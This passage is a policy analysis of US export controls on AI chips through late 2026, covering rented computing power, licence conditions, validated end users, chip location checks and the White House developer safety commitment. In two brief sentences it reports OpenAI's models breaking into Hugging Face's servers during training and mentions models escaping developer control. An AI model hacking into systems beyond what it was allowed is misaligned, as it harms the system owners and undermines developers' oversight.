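The control on weights covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Perkins Coie estimated was roughly double the training of the most advanced models of the time. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, so its coverage would have shrunk as open models improved. A closed model that a company built on top of an open one was covered only if the company added more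 than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. The rule also applied to models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips.

The rule came closer to regulating AI models themselves than any earlier US chip rule. But it used the amount of training as a proxy for how dangerous a model was, and the security measures it required were meant to prevent theft. A company in Tokyo could have received untested model weights if it stored them securely.

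### A year without enforcement

Days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months, while BIS ignored most of it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that the legal status of this non-enforcement was in doubt. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the press release announcing it was a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the finding to have little practical effect, because the auditor cannot make BIS enforce anything.

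Confusion about the ultimate-parent test was more serious. The test predated the Diffusion Rule, but the rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the same provision as the new worldwide licence requirement. An exporter who read that BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement could conclude that it no longer needed a licence to export those chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

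The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected this on 31 May 2026. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, it said that exporters still need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company itself is. The bureau presented this as clarifying a duty that had existed since 2023. It also told "bona fide" data centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using the chips they had. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that the guidance doesn't define "bona fide".

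This is a poor way to run a compulsory licence. For a year, exporters had to compare a press release with the history of two regulations to learn whether they needed permission, and some presumably got the answer wrong in good faith. The guidance also did not restrict renting. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the chips through its Malaysian subsidiary, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company it did not own.

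### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Singapore could therefore lawfully rent chips to a Chinese customer who was not allowed to buy them.

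The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that freedom. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The bureau filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce used its powers under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual round of comments beforehand. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, a term that a recent executive order substituted for "AI".

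The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

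The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country when all of the following hold:

- The items are advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology.
- The party sending them has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides remote computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.
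- The computing power so provided exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

Officials review these applications case by case, so the section is not a ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for each user of an online shop or social network, because BIS does not consider them the same threat.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller whose Malaysian customer advertises in Chinese to AI companies in Shenzhen cannot protect itself by not asking who rents the chips. But if a customer deceives a seller who had no reason for suspicion, the seller does not have knowledge and does not need a licence under this section. The licence requirement therefore depends on what customers tell sellers and how carefully sellers check, which is why the rule also demands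 "robust due diligence".

Section 744.24 applies to the chips rather than to the rental of their computing power, so BIS can regulate cloud computing without declaring that a cloud service is an export. The duty stays with the chips even if their owner changes customers after delivery. But a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States exports nothing, so a Chinese company that rents computing power there seems to fall outside the section. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

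American chips remain subject to the rule when they are built into foreign-made equipment. Export law often ignores a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explain that this allowance does not apply here. They also call some of the rule's claims about earlier data centre deals with Chinese customers "contestable", which suggests that a court may have to settle whether those deals were lawful.

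### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

At 15,800 per chip, the threshold is about 760 H100s. Set beside the limits in the Diffusion Rule, it looks small:

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rental threshold, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | about 760 |
| Small orders under the Diffusion Rule, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country quota under the Diffusion Rule | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
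| Country quota with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |

The Malaysian company with 2,000 chips could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer without triggering section 744.24, but not 1,000. Because the limit is set in TPP, the number of chips needed to reach it falls as chips improve. For Nvidia's later B200, at about 36,000 TPP per chip, that number is roughly 330.

A cluster of 760 H100s, just under the threshold, would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. These estimates assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common rate in large training runs. Using 8-bit numbers might halve the times. The BIS threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier training run in any single data centre that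 stays below it.

A limit of 760 chips is too high to prevent other dangerous work. The Stanford fine-tuning that cost less than $600 used a tiny fraction of that number, and a few hundred chips are plenty to run copies of a capable model for a hacking campaign.

A provider might split a large customer across several buildings, so the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Four linked sites with 700 chips each count as 2,800, well over the threshold. If four unconnected companies each rented out 700, apparently none of them would cross it. Splitting the chips this way would be a real handicap for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would hardly matter for running a finished model, since each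 site can run its own copies. Providers also need to know how to add up the computing power rented by several Chinese tenants in one building, and Morrison Foerster list the mechanics of aggregation among the main issues for public comment.

### Five more countries, and an exclusion for American companies

In the rule's other large change, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or less favourable treatment under export controls.

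Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The 2,000 chips could therefore go to the data centre near Kuala Lumpur without an application if an American cloud company owned it, but would need one if a Malaysian company did. Section 744.24 still applies to American companies, so one that planned to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer would need a licence to do so.

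There is a fair argument for treating American and foreign operators differently, since American prosecutors and regulators can reach a company in Seattle more easily than one in Johor. But doing so also favours American cloud companies over their local competitors, and where a company is headquartered is weak evidence of how carefully it screens its tenants. A Malaysian operator with excellent controls may reasonably object to waiting when a careless American one does not have to.

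The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence, several of its exceptions and the export classification for model weights. BIS kept an exception for chips that companies ship abroad for manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of its control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. American export rules no longer list AI model weights as a controlled item in their own right, so officials who want to stop a particular model from leaving the country must again rely on the improvised powers that Lutnick used in June.

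### What a chip licence tests

As the November rule describes it, the control does not require a developer to show safety test results or even name the model it plans to train. The exemption for recommender systems comes closest to assessing the software, but it depends on the type of program, not its safety.

In explaining the rule's purpose, BIS mentions dangerous uses of AI, including cyber-espionage, disinformation and developing better weapons of mass destruction. But the rule is concerned with hostile states that might use AI in these ways. It does not address a model that escapes its developer's control, or one that a well-meaning company releases and a criminal misuses.

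The licences also do not apply to most of the companies that build the most capable models, because selling chips to an American developer for a data centre in Texas is not an export. The share of unsafe deployments that goes through review (c in the earlier formula) is therefore zero for American developers working at home. Chip licences could not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face's servers in July.

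### Whether fewer chips mean less danger

Chip licences could still reduce danger without anyone examining a model. A developer who cannot get enough computing power has to train a smaller model or wait. If that developer works for a hostile military, the delay is useful whether or not anyone could have judged the model in advance. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, makes this argument for the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it will keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead. The Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the hardware, so controlling shipments while ignoring rentals made little sense.

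For safety, a more important argument is that chip controls would make a licensing law more effective if they slowed foreign developers down, because refusing to license an American model achieves little once a comparable foreign one is available. A government could also attach safety conditions to chip licences. BIS already requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their remote users, and it could in principle require a large foreign data centre to refuse tenants who had not tested their models.

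But the delay may be short, and the US government has not consistently sought it. CSIS describes developers making do with many weaker chips, which they can rent as well as buy. China also makes its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, much more advanced than the 14 to 16 nanometres at which US controls had tried to hold Chinese factories. And once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it on whatever chips they have.

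The January rule on H200-class chips is even harder to reconcile with a strategy of delay. Moolenaar says that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true, since the H200 is no longer the most advanced, but the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. If a maker shipped 400,000 chips of this class to American customers, the January cap would allow up to 200,000 for China and Macau. Those chips would total about 3.2 billion TPP, four times what the Diffusion Rule would have granted Switzerland. Officials can refuse any application under the cap. Still, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so a better chance of building frontier models.

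The controls also have drawbacks. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* predicts that proposed laws on remote access would probably restrict what adversaries can build, but would also limit innovation in the United States. A refusal or long delay for a hospital in Jakarta or a university in São Paulo is an ordinary false refusal. The November rule makes more of these likely because it adds buyers from five countries, most of them harmless, to the queue.

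The licences probably reduce the computing power that Chinese developers can get, and the November rule closes the easiest legal way round them. How much this improves safety depends on whether the developers held back would have released more dangerous models than those left alone, and the licensing process includes no check of this. It is plausible for an army's cyber unit, but much less certain that a commercial laboratory in Hangzhou would release more dangerous models than one in San Francisco.

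## What applicants promise, and who checks the promises

An official in Washington who reviews a chip licence will probably never see the data centre where the chips are going. The official has to rely on assurances, and their value varies widely depending on who gives them, whether anyone can check them before the chips leave, and what the consequences of lying would be.

Applicants vouch for most of their assurances themselves. An outside firm that the applicant pays can vouch for some, and a foreign government can vouch for others. A chip can also provide a kind of assurance by sending a signed message that shows roughly where it is.

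| Who vouches | Typical assurance | Who can check it, and when | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | No military user will get access | Officials, from records before approval; afterwards mostly by inspection | Fines, prison, loss of licences |
| Paid third party | The chip performs as described | Officials, who can repeat the test at any time | Loss of accreditation and of future business |
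| Foreign government | The technology will be safe inside its borders | US officials, mostly afterwards and with that government's consent | Loss of the arrangement, or trade penalties |
| Hardware | The chip is within some distance of a known place | Whoever runs the checking server, while the chip is switched on | Depends on finding the person who tampered with it |

An assurance about future conduct also cannot be checked until the exporter no longer has the chips. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export, but nobody can verify in advance that a cloud company in Shenzhen will turn away a military customer, even if the company is honest now.

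### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Suppose an American exporter wants to sell 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to that cloud company in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider the sale case by case if the chip was already on the American market in January 2026, has a TPP below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips must also go from the United States to a user in China or Macau. If the Shenzhen company wanted the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, officials would start from a presumption of denial.

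To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a list of conditions. It can file the certificate with the application or commit to filing it before the chips leave, so officials can begin reviewing the application before they have the certificate.

| Condition | Who vouches | Fact testable before shipment, or promise? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance matches the application | Independent laboratory | Fact, tested on a sample |
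| Exports to China and Macau are at most half of US sales | Applicant | Fact, from sales records |
| Exports will not delay American orders | Applicant | Fact for existing orders; promise for new ones |
| Exports will not take factory capacity from American customers | Applicant | Mostly a forecast |
| The buyer screens its customers | Buyer, through the applicant | The written procedure is a fact; following it is a promise |
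| List of remote users linked to eight named countries | Buyer, through the applicant | Fact for the names listed; silent on later customers |
| No military use | Applicant | Fact for the current status of named parties; promise about later use |
| Models trained on rented chips go only to disclosed users | Buyer, through the applicant | Promise |
| The site is physically secure | Buyer, through the applicant | Fact, but only for someone who can visit |

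The laboratory test is the best-protected item on the list. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It picks a sample from each batch and measures four things, including processing performance and the speed of the links between chips. That should fix the weakness CSIS found in the 2022 controls, under which a chipmaker could understate link speed.

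The exporter still chooses the laboratory, pays it and passes its certificate to BIS. In other industries, auditors who depend on their clients for work have skewed reports in their clients' favor. A chip laboratory would find this harder, because BIS could test a chip from the same batch and compare the results. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name a replacement.

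But the test only establishes that a chip is an H200. The main danger in selling one to a buyer in Shenzhen is what someone will do with it, and the rule relies on much weaker evidence about that.

Sales records are fairly good evidence of compliance with the volume cap. The rule's introduction expresses the cap in shipments and its legal text in total TPP, but for a single product the two measures are equivalent. The count runs from the product's launch to the application date. An exporter that inflated its American sales would contradict its own invoices, and officials could compare its figure for China with customs data.

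The supply conditions are harder to judge. An exporter can show its existing orders, but it also has to certify that exports will not delay orders it hasn't yet received. For the condition on factory capacity, officials have to work out what a chip factory would have made for American customers without the Chinese order, and no record shows this.

The exporter obtains a description of the buyer's procedures for screening customers and sends it to BIS. It also sends a list of intended remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus or Macau. Officials can check those names against their lists of banned companies before they decide. But the list covers only the customers the buyer expects when the exporter applies, and the rule sets no timetable for updating it. A customer could also stay off the list by using a front company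 in Singapore with a hidden owner.

If China's armed forces always have access to the best commercial AI, as American officials argued in 2022, a Chinese buyer could sign the assurance against military use in good faith and still be unable to keep it. Defenders of the January rule can reply that an online retailer is a smaller risk than a weapons laboratory, and that officials can still refuse any application. That is a fair reason to review each buyer, but the decision then depends on the officials' judgement of the buyer, and the signed assurance adds little.

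One condition comes close to regulating the release of models. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that rented the chips from publishing an open-weight model without American permission. BIS would have great trouble enforcing the condition, because there is no reliable way to tell from finished weights which chips they were trained on.

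The rule commits the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate", but doesn't name any. American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre in China. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, and its standard estimate for completing the form is just under half an hour. That estimate covers only the paperwork, and the rule gives no separate estimate for investigating a customer.

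The rule also doesn't set a penalty for a false certificate. The general statute, the Export Control Reform Act, allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. It also allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, so if the 10,000 chips sold for $300 million, the civil fine could reach $600 million.

Those penalties are a much greater threat to the American exporter than to the Shenzhen company, which decides who uses the chips but does not have to appear in an American court. BIS could ban the company from buying more American technology, but it would keep the chips it already had. The exporter might also escape punishment if the buyer had deceived it and it had no reason to be suspicious.

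### Validated end users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a buyer as a "validated end user", which lets suppliers ship to it without separate licences. This makes more sense than reviewing each shipment when a company will keep buying chips for years. The programme originally covered other kinds of customer in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in October.

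A company, or a supplier on its behalf, applies by sending the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of the items it wants and information about the company. BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* begins with every name the company uses, a precaution against a banned company applying under an alias. When the programme began, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that officials may also ask a data centre for details of its customers and security.

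A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviews the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-User Review Committee Procedures* require a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. Members look at the company's record of civilian use and compliance with export law, its ability to prevent diversion, its dealings with foreign companies, and whether it agrees to inspections. A refused company can still apply for ordinary licences, so refusal mainly makes access less convenient.

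The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided data centre approvals into two types. A universal approval covers a company based in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries, and lets it build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. A national approval covers a single country. While BIS was not enforcing the rule, it was unclear how much these categories mattered in practice, and BIS has since repealed most of the rule. The conditions for approval are still useful because they are the most detailed assurances BIS has written for data centres.

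The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, as of August 2026, prohibit windows in core server areas. A site must have either guards who patrol day and night or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company must have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software that detect tampering. It must also vet staff who can enter unescorted, and exclude anyone who has worked for the government or armed forces of China or another arms-embargoed country.

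Some conditions protect model weights from theft. The company must calculate how fast data can leave through each interface that gives access to the weights. If a thief could extract the whole file through an interface in six months or less, the company must restrict that interface to specific functions, such as answering users' requests. For a one-terabyte file, six months means a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than a home internet connection. These conditions covered only the weights that the Diffusion Rule controlled, a category BIS has since abolished.

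An accredited outside assessor must attest every year that the site meets the security standards that US federal agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified data. The company itself reports twice a year on the chips it has received, including chips lost, damaged or resold. It must report any theft in transit within 30 days and keep its records for five years.

This is stronger than the January rule in two ways. The company agrees to inspections in advance, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to negotiate access after something has gone wrong. BIS also treats everything in the application as a "continuing representation", so the company must promptly report any important change and cannot defend itself by saying that a statement was true at the time of the application.

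One weak point is that an applicant can qualify with a "credible plan" to meet the security standards instead of a record of meeting them. The Diffusion Rule also gave companies a year to comply with the most demanding standards, so BIS could approve a data centre that did not yet have the required security. Another weak point is that the yearly assessment covers security but not customers. Companies with a national approval must send BIS a list of current customers every six months, but those with a universal approval need not, although they may operate in many more countries.

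A validated company that makes a false statement could lose its status in one country or worldwide, as well as future licences. For a cloud provider with sites in ten countries, that could do more harm than a fine. This risk is probably the main reason to trust a validated company's assurances more than those of a buyer who wants one large shipment and may never buy again.

### When a government gives its word

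On its own territory, a foreign government can open crates at customs, search warehouses and punish local companies that resell chips, none of which an exporter or BIS can do there. Washington has therefore asked governments as well as buyers for promises. Export Compliance Daily reported that the 2024 programme required a data centre's host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

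Under the Diffusion Rule, a government that made such promises could double its country's quota to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Validated companies had separate allowances. By early 2027, a company with a national approval could have built up 5,064,000,000 TPP in one country, or about 320,000 H100s. That is roughly three times the doubled quota, and none of it would have counted against the country's quota.

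Under the guidelines, a company based outside the partner countries could get a national approval only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and could lose the approval if either government ended the arrangement. The main regulation allows officials to seek government assurances before they approve a company, but does not require them to.

A draft rule of early 2026 took a different approach, according to press reports. It would have required more as the number of chips rose, in steps from about 1,000 to 200,000. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft, so nobody knows how it would have worked. The idea was sensible, since 1,000 chips are too few to justify a treaty, while 200,000 H100s would be four times a country's basic quota under the Diffusion Rule. But thresholds give buyers a reason to split their orders so that each falls just below one of them, and officials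 would have needed a way to spot secretly connected buyers.

Assurances from governments are the hardest to verify. A laboratory can't test a promise to enforce the law well, and American officials need the same government's permission to inspect. The host government may also want the data centre for its jobs and prestige, and so be reluctant to find fault with it. If the assurance is false, Washington can end the arrangement or, under the November rule, restrict imports from the country. Either step would damage relations with a country that Washington may need for other reasons, so an official might hesitate to act on a violation for which a private company would have lost its approval.

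### Chips that report where they are

A chip's location is one fact that officials might be able to check without trusting the buyer or its government. In the method under discussion, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

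d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away, too far for a 6-millisecond round trip even at the full speed of light.

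A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. A chip that doesn't reply may be on a ship to China, or it may be broken, in storage or switched off. Officials would have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before they send somebody to look for it.

The signature ties a reply to a particular chip. If a smuggler copied the secret key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign replies as if it were a chip in Shenzhen. The method therefore replaces trust in the buyer with trust in the chip's designer to make the key very hard to extract.

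Even a perfectly accurate location report would not show who is using a chip or what is running on it. The Malaysian data centre in the earlier example could keep all 2,000 of its chips in Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a developer in Shenzhen, and every chip would still pass the location check. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes the checks as a way to detect smuggling, which is a narrower aim than controlling use.

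The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Its text offers several options, although people often describe it as a tracking law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic on-site audits, periodic certificates from an American company that it still controls its chips, location checks by landmark server, and other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce might choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, interprets the committee's March 2026 version as requiring only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department would choose. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

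So the act could lead to location checks in hardware or to another signed statement from a company. Rehman objects mainly to the audits, because the bill calls them "periodic" and does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why inspectors of nuclear sites make surprise visits. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on it.

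The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June, Huizenga (2026), a Michigan Republican, proposed an amendment under which the Commerce Department would start by assessing which mechanisms would work. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by mid-July senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. The defence act nearly always passes, and Rehman expected its final text in December. The chip bill had not become law by early December.

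The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this.

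### The developers' joint commitment

AI developers have made much looser promises about their models. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page document at the White House. Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

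It has four parts, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
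- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The commitment covers training as well as deployment, so its terms would apply to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before OpenAI released the models involved.

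President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it created no legal duties, and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the promises, but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

The original document contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline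 for finishing their work.

Under these deadlines, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably use, and the company writes those standards itself. The laboratory that tests an H200 measures whether the chip exceeds the figures the exporter gave in the licence application. An auditor asked whether a developer's controls "work" has no such figures, so two competent auditors could disagree.

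The commitment also has weaker safeguards for independence than the January rule. BIS defines what disqualifies a chip laboratory and can reject one for any reason, whereas the reported terms of the commitment give no one outside the company the power to reject its auditor. Trump cast doubt on such audits when he told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, an external auditor can do little more than check whether the company followed its own procedures.

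The commitment allows developers to release a model before the audit is finished. A developer could launch a new model in January with an auditor who had only just started, without breaking the commitment. The commitment also imposes no penalty on a developer that lies about its controls, although California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might.

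## Assurances that expire, go out of date or are never delivered

The six AI companies that signed the White House commitment are supposed to have external auditors by 31 December 2026. A company that misses this deadline can keep its models on the market and release new ones, because no clearance depended on the commitment. Licensing regimes usually attach a consequence to a failed assurance, and the right consequence depends on how the assurance failed.

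Suppose the data centre near Kuala Lumpur holds a one-year licence for its chips. Its assurances could fail in four ways:

| Event | Example | Response that usually fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The licence runs out on 31 December | Automatic suspension, or a grace period if the operator applied for renewal in time |
| Staleness | A Beijing company buys the largest tenant in June | A duty to report the change, then a new review; revocation if the operator hides it |
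| Failure to deliver | The half-yearly report on the chips is six weeks late | A short extension, then a fine or suspension, and tighter conditions next time |
| False from the start | The operator vouched for a tenant it knew to be a front for an army | Revocation and penalties |

An operator's blame for a failed assurance doesn't always match the danger it creates. If a tenant changes owners, the operator hasn't lied, but its chips may now serve the customer that officials wanted to exclude. A fine wouldn't address that risk. An operator whose report is late has broken a promise, but its site may be perfectly safe, and suspending its licence could cut off a hospital that rents some of the chips.

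When a report doesn't arrive, officials in Washington often cannot tell whether the operator is disorganised or has sold the chips. A short grace period followed by automatic suspension handles this fairly well, since an honest operator will use the time to send the report and a dishonest one gains only a few weeks.

The other responses have limits too. A fine deters delay only if it is larger than what the operator gains by delaying, and tighter conditions on the next licence matter only to an operator that needs one. Officials can sensibly overlook a report that is a day late, but operators soon learn which deadlines officials ignore.

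### Whether silence means yes or no

The FDA uses opposite defaults for testing and selling new drugs. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects, but it must wait for approval before selling the drug. If the agency falls behind, trials can still go ahead while sales are delayed. This is reasonable because a mistake in a small supervised trial harms far fewer people than a mistake in a drug on general sale.

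The rules also need to settle what happens when a licence expires before the agency has decided whether to renew it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most American agencies, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely request for renewal. Congress exempted export controls from this provision, so an export licence expires on its end date even if the application for the next one is still pending.

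The default also determines who has to act first. In September 2025 BIS issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. BIS then suspended the rule during a trade truce with China. The Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to last until 9 November 2026, and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains that the restrictions would then return. Officials had to act to prevent this, and shortly before the deadline they moved the date to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

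BIS set no end date when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters spent eighteen months working out which parts still applied. A suspension with an end date at least forces somebody to decide what happens next. But exporters with Chinese customers must now prepare for suspended restrictions to return in January without knowing whether they will.

### Samsung and SK hynix lose their standing permission

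An ordinary US export licence usually lasts four years. As with validated status, an applicant who learns of an important change has to tell BIS at once. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. In principle, these rules deal with out-of-date assurances long before a licence expires, but they depend on the applicant noticing and reporting the change, sometimes against its own interest.

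Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory chip makers, run factories in China that use American equipment. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that BIS gave them a waiver after the controls of October 2022 and validated status the following year. That status was better than a licence and had no end date.

BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended this authorization. The notice was published on 2 September and took effect on 31 December, giving the companies 120 days. It also covered a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. BIS did not accuse the companies of diverting equipment or say that any of their assurances had gone out of date. The Commerce Department called the old arrangement a "Biden-era loophole". As far as the public record shows, the revocation resulted from a change in government policy rather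 than any change at the factories.

BIS expected the revocation to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year, with 495 hours of form-filling. It then reduced the work by issuing annual licences. *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (The Star, 2025) reported on 30 December, a day before the old status ended, that both companies had received them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC got one for its plant in Nanjing, and *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quotes the company as saying its suppliers would not need individual licences. The chipmakers kept much of the old convenience, but the new licences limit quantities and the companies must reapply every year.

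Officials once had to vote to remove a validated company, but now they can end its access by letting its one-year licence expire. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report from early November, describes SK hynix as still negotiating its 2027 licence for equipment to maintain its Dalian plant, which it also wants to expand. Executives from its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, and the department had neither approved the expansion nor formally refused it.

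For a company that needs the equipment, this silence amounts to a refusal, with no reasons the company could answer. It also gives officials something to bargain with. Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York and says it needs the earnings from Dalian to help pay for them. AsiaOne's sources describe the New York plants and the Dalian equipment as part of the same negotiation, although the plants have no bearing on whether the equipment would help China's armed forces. Short licences keep officials' information current, but they also give officials this leverage every year.

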